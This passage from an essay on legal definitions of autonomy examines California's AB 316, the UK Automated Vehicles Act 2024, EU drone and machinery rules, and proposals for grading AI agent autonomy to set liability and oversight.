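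The same section defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". It uses autonomy to identify the systems it covers but bars defendants from using autonomy as an excuse. This is consistent, because the definition describes how a system works and the rule determines what a defendant may argue in court. The section covers both systems that acted entirely alone and systems that somebody supervised, so a company can't escape the rule by adding or removing a human supervisor.

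The law may change few results in the short term. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence, and described the bill as ruling it out in advance. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text allows evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable and on the comparative fault of others.

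Autonomy can therefore still affect liability indirectly. Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a cyclist while its supervisor is dealing with another robot. The company can't argue that it owes nothing because the robot acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the swerve. That argument may sound more plausible the more independently a robot chooses its actions. A court would have to separate the permitted argument about foreseeability from the forbidden one about autonomy, even when both rely on the same test records.

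The company can also argue that the supervisor reacted too slowly. This argument helps little if the supervisor is its employee, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. It could help much more if the supervisor works for a contractor, or if the person expected to intervene is a customer in the driver's seat. AB 316 prevents a company from shifting the blame to its machine but still allows it to blame the person supervising the machine.

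## Definitions that avoid the contradiction

British law protects the person whom AB 316 leaves open to liability. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), someone at the controls of an authorised self-driving car generally does not commit an offence through the way the car drives itself. People can rely on that immunity only if they know when the car counts as driving itself, so the definition matters.

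### Naming what the person is not doing

Under section 1(5), a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". Apart from controlling the vehicle or monitoring for that purpose, nothing a person does affects whether it is travelling autonomously.

This allows slower oversight. When nobody is at the controls, a licensed company must oversee the journey and take responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), which summarises the review that led to the Act, explains that this oversight does not require staff to monitor the driving environment, but they respond when a vehicle alerts them to a breakdown, a collision or a problem it can't handle. The UK government's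 *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* adds that companies will have to monitor the status of their vehicles and journeys, which could include locations and loads. An employee could follow 40 shuttles on a map and send a mechanic to one of them, and all 40 would still be travelling autonomously. If the definition had excluded all monitoring, following the shuttles on a map could have been enough to stop them counting as autonomous.

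Section 1(5) still depends on what somebody is doing at the time, so a nervous user who watches the road, ready to grab the wheel, stops the car from travelling "autonomously". Parliament limited the problem by attaching the main legal consequences to other tests. To be authorised, a car must be designed to travel autonomously and be *capable* of doing so safely and legally. According to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a car that needs somebody to monitor it for safety does not have that capability. The user's immunity depends on whether the self-driving feature is switched on, so the nervous user is still immune.

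One provision still fits the definition badly. When the car needs its user to take over, it issues a "transition demand" with a time limit, and the authorisation rules must ensure that it continues to travel autonomously until the time runs out. A user who responds properly will study the road before taking over, which seems to be monitoring with a view to immediate intervention. On a literal reading of the definition, the car then stops travelling autonomously before the time runs out. The definition in Britain's 2018 Act on automated vehicles avoided this by referring to a car that "does not need to be monitored".

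Uber's argument in San Francisco would have gained it little under the British Act. If a car needs an attentive person behind the wheel, that person is the driver and is liable in the ordinary way. If nobody is in a position to control the car, using it on a road is an offence unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed company is overseeing the journey. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone. A company therefore can't escape regulation by denying that its car is autonomous, because the law covers both cases.

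Nobody has tested these definitions in practice. The UK government can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and in June 2026 it was still consulting on a draft. It aims to have the detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

### The drone definition rewritten

The EU's drone regulation calls an operation autonomous when the remote pilot is unable to intervene, which left it unclear whether a 40-second radio failure changes the status of an ordinary flight. A drafter who copied the British car definition might write:

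> An unmanned aircraft flies autonomously while its equipment controls the flight and no individual is monitoring the aircraft or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

This definition no longer presupposes a pilot who is also absent, but it gives odd results when the control link fails. If the pilot can still see the drone, they are watching it with a view to stepping in, even though the controls are dead, so the flight isn't autonomous. If the drone is out of sight and the failed link also carried its camera pictures, nobody can monitor it, and the same 600 metres count as autonomous flight.

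The British Act avoids such results by also asking what the designers intended. For drones, the natural equivalent is the operator's plan:

> An operation is autonomous if the operator plans for the aircraft's equipment to control any part of the flight, except to end it safely after a failure, while no individual is monitoring the aircraft or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

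| The 40 seconds | Present EU wording, read literally | Car definition copied | Definition based on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link fails; drone is in the pilot's sight and set to return home | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Link fails; drone is out of sight and set to return home | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Link fails; drone is out of sight and set to finish its inspection | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
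| Route passes behind a hill where the signal always drops | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Link works, but the only supervisor is busy with another of 20 drones | Unclear | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Under the last version, an operator knows before take-off whether the flight counts as piloted, and losing the radio link can't change that. An operator who wants the flight to count as piloted has to program the drone to return home if the link fails, which is sensible for the law to encourage.

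Under the new wording, the supervisor of 20 drones in the bottom row would no longer be their pilot, so the law would lose the identifiable person whom the Law Commission wanted to keep. It would have to make the operating company responsible instead, as the car Act does with its licensed operators. Legislators would also need to define "remote pilot" as the person appointed to the job, so that a pilot whose radio fails is still a pilot.

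### Limiting the absence

The EU's Machinery Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor, as having a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without the *permanent* interaction of an operator. The regulation also provides for a supervisor, who remotely receives information or alerts and gives the machine limited orders but does not watch it permanently. This role is consistent with the definition because it is intermittent, and the definition excludes only constant involvement.

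Technical standards for similar machines use stricter wording. Tiusanen and colleagues quote ISO 17757, which covers earth-moving and mining machines and defines autonomous operation as working "without operator interaction", although an operator may still supply a destination. A 2024 ISO standard for farm machinery uses the same words, according to slides from the German engineering association VDMA (2024). A weeding robot that works for ten hours and needs an operator's help for five minutes in each hour would leave the ISO mode ten times a day, but the 50 minutes of help wouldn't take it outside the EU definition.

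"Permanent" sets a very low bar, because a machine could meet the definition even if an operator had to hold down a safety switch for nine hours out of ten. A drafter could solve this by stating how long the machine must be able to work without an operator. The weakness matters less here than it would in a definition that set the regulation's scope, because the regulation covers machinery in general. Its requirements are aimed at manufacturers and other businesses such as importers, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. A machine that falls outside the definition must still meet the ordinary safety rules.

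The duties on manufacturers also reduce how much depends on the supervisor. *Driverless mobile machines*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, reasons that without a driver, something other than human intervention has to prevent collisions, ideally a technical solution. The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to CEMA, the European farm machinery association, in *The new machinery regulation is published*. When the Commission adds oversight requirements to match the AI Act's, it will have to avoid requiring constant watching, which would contradict the supervisor's role.

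### Allocating the work

A drafter can also list the tasks and who does each one, instead of classifying the whole machine as autonomous or not. SAE's driving levels and the ship code both do this. The British Act does something similar with legal duties. Each authorisation must state how a self-driving feature is switched on and off, where it may be used, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control. While the feature is on, the user-in-charge is not responsible for the driving but remains responsible for matters such as insurance, the load, children's seatbelts and tolls.

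Responsibility is hardest to assign when a task passes from machine to person. Suppose a car gives its user ten seconds to take over and the user does nothing. The user is immune if the car runs a red light after eight seconds, but can be guilty of the offence if it does so after twelve, unless the car ran the light because it failed to meet the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user. The Law Commissions also considered a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before its user takes over. Under the Act, the user is not guilty of an offence that results from the car's mistake, provided they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver could.

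Dividing tasks between the user and the system can remove a contradiction and still give the user unreasonable tasks. SAE expects the user of a Level 3 car to notice a burst tyre. German law expects users to respond to "obvious circumstances", and French law to emergency vehicles. The Law Commissions rejected all of these requirements as too demanding for someone who has been told not to pay attention. For example, a user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. The Law Commissions would have the law require users to respond only to a transition demand that they can see, hear and feel.

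The list also has to be complete. Police officers can order a driver to stop, so Parliament had to provide for a car that has no driver to hear the order. Officers may now direct the vehicle's equipment, and a car with a user-in-charge may respond by issuing a transition demand and passing on the message. A list of only steering, braking and lookout would have left out responding to the police. Weapons have a similar but smaller problem. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate a weapon's trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, and describe a Samsung sentry gun that is autonomous only in targeting.

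### Leaving autonomy out of scope

Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that regulators should stop arguing about "autonomy" and work out where the human role is changing. They distinguish *direct control*, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from *indirect control*, which is how far people can trust the machine's performance, for example because engineers have tested it rigorously. A regulator could require evidence of either or both without deciding whether a system is autonomous. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett similarly argues that legislators should define the scope of a law by the sources of the risks they want to reduce, such as facial recognition or the ability to act on the physical world, rather than by the term "artificial intelligence".

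The setting can also determine scope. The Law Commissions limited their proposals to roads and other public places. They left out ports, quarries and private car parks with barriers, where existing law on workplace safety and occupiers' liability seemed sufficient. A company can easily tell whether its site has a barrier, and adding a supervisor doesn't change whether the site is covered.

Definitions based on the human role are easier to manipulate. The British offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight doesn't contain the word "autonomous". It applies when no individual is exercising control or "in position to exercise" it. That individual doesn't have to be in the vehicle, as a user-in-charge does. A company might therefore put an employee at a remote console, with a steering wheel and responsibility for many cars, and argue that the offence doesn't apply. The employee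 would not have a user-in-charge's immunity, and a court might well decide that someone with 20 cars is in no position to control any of them. Even so, the company would be making Uber's argument again, with a remote worker in place of the operator in the seat.

Risk works better as the main filter. The EU AI Act largely relies on it, since the Act's heavy duties depend on what a system is for. But once a law covers an activity, someone still has to decide how much human oversight each system needs, and that depends partly on how independently the system works.

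### Grading AI agents

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose grading an agent's autonomy by inspecting its code, without running it. They worked with AutoGen, a framework for building agents from language models, and divided autonomy into *impact* and *oversight*. Three researchers scored ten applications as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The last column of the table shows the raters' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

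| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated "higher" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment (impact) | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the computer it runs on | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Steps fixed in advance | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
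| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | None | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which the researchers call substantial. But the raters agreed least about what the agents could do, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know. Developers can add their own tools to the framework, so the code that a rater checks may not show every action an agent can take.

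An inspector could check several of the facts behind these scores. In AutoGen, they could read the setting that determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only at the end, or never. They could also list the tools the agent may use and check whether it runs in a sealed-off environment and keeps logs. These facts stay the same whether or not somebody is watching, so a company couldn't lower the score by hiring someone to supervise in name only.

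The setting can be misleading, though. An agent set to "always" may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply for when the user is silent. In some applications, one component consulted the user but the components that did the work did not. Cihon and colleagues also wonder whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. The overnight recruitment agent is similarly hard to grade, because it needs approval for its messages to candidates but not for its other actions. An inspector would do better to grade it by type of action than to give it one score.

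Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief by a European think tank, would use five levels of autonomy to decide who is liable for harm. The user would remain largely liable at levels 1 and 2, responsibility would begin to move to the developer at levels 3 and 4, and developers and providers would bear more of it at level 5. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has one self-driving test and two modes, with or without a user-in-charge, although the brief presents it as a precedent that relies on levels of autonomy. The English and Scottish Law Commissions chose not to tie their proposals to SAE's levels. In their full report, they accepted that the technology forms a continuum but wanted a clear legal line, because "humans either pay attention or they do not".

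A gradual shift of liability would be hard to apply to a programming agent whose user switches approvals on and off during the day, because a court would need to know which setting was on when the harm occurred. Interface recommends mandatory logs of agents' decisions, which would help whether or not anyone adopted the levels. The two ratings that Zheng and colleagues reported from ExxonMobil in 2026 seem more practical, because a user's approvals affect only the permission rating, not the capability rating.

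Grades of autonomy are a poor way to decide whether a law applies at all, because developers would design systems to score just below the threshold. They are better suited to deciding how much oversight a covered system needs at its "level of autonomy", a question that Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves open. A system graded one level too high or too low would then get somewhat too much or too little oversight, but it would still be regulated.

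### The case for loose definitions

Perhaps legislators shouldn't try so hard to define autonomy precisely. Courts can read statutes in light of their purpose, as the EU's Court of Justice did when it treated a credit score as a decision so that companies couldn't evade the GDPR. Regulators can issue guidance, as Britain's aviation authority did for drones that fly home after losing their link. Companies can also use a precise definition, such as the weighting rule in New York's hiring law, to work out exactly what to avoid to stay outside the law.

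For example, UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum of ten seconds for a transition demand, while the British Act requires only a period long enough for the user to prepare and take over. The Law Commissions declined to name a number because the evidence didn't support one. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told them that the time should depend on what users are typically allowed to do, such as eating, texting or watching a film. A manufacturer that only had to provide ten seconds could let its users become absorbed in a film and still comply. Under the British Act, it has to convince the regulator that its users would be ready in time.

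Safety standards are even looser. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Respondents to an official call for evidence did not clearly define the phrase, and participants in government workshops often found it ambiguous. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes defining it by behaviours that an assessor can test, such as controlling the vehicle and anticipating hazards. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a neater benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Either test can change as the technology improves, without a new Act.

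This is convincing where an expert checks a machine before anyone relies on it. It is much less convincing for a person in the driver's seat, who can't ask the regulator mid-journey whether the law requires them to watch the road. The British Act is precise about who is responsible for the driving and loose about how good the driving must be, which seems right. But Parliament left "immediate intervention" undefined, so it is unclear whether a remote worker who glances at each car every 30 seconds would meet that standard, though guidance could settle this.

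Some of the defects in definitions of autonomy are of this kind, and others are not.

| Defect | Can interpretation or guidance mend it? |
|---|---|
| A vague threshold, such as "some degree" of independence | Yes, and the guidance can change with the technology |
| An ordinary flight that becomes autonomous when its radio fails | Yes, because a court or regulator can ask what the operator planned |
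| A nominal human whose presence takes a decision outside the law | Mostly, but someone has to find out what the reviewer really does |
| A company that claims its supervised machine isn't autonomous | Often, but perhaps only after the machine has been on the road for some time |
| A strict contradiction between definition and duty | Only if a court disregards some of the words |
| An empty class that results from physical limits | No, because no interpretation gives a person more time to react |
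| A duty that nobody holds | No, because a court can't create a licence or appoint a supervisor |

To resolve a strict contradiction, a court would have to choose between the definition and the duty, and the people bound by the law couldn't know in advance which it would choose. That is especially unfair if breaking the duty is a crime. Guidance is also limited because a regulator can't rewrite the statute it is explaining. California's new definition of an autonomous vehicle may face that objection.

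Loose drafting helps least when an older law assumes that a person is present. British rules on taxis and buses assume a responsible person in the vehicle, and the Law Commissions found it unclear how the rules would apply to a service without one. They thought this uncertainty could let a determined company run an entirely unlicensed service and could deter a cautious one from starting, for fear of needing a licence it couldn't obtain. To address this, they recommended a new kind of permit for services with no driver or user-in-charge.
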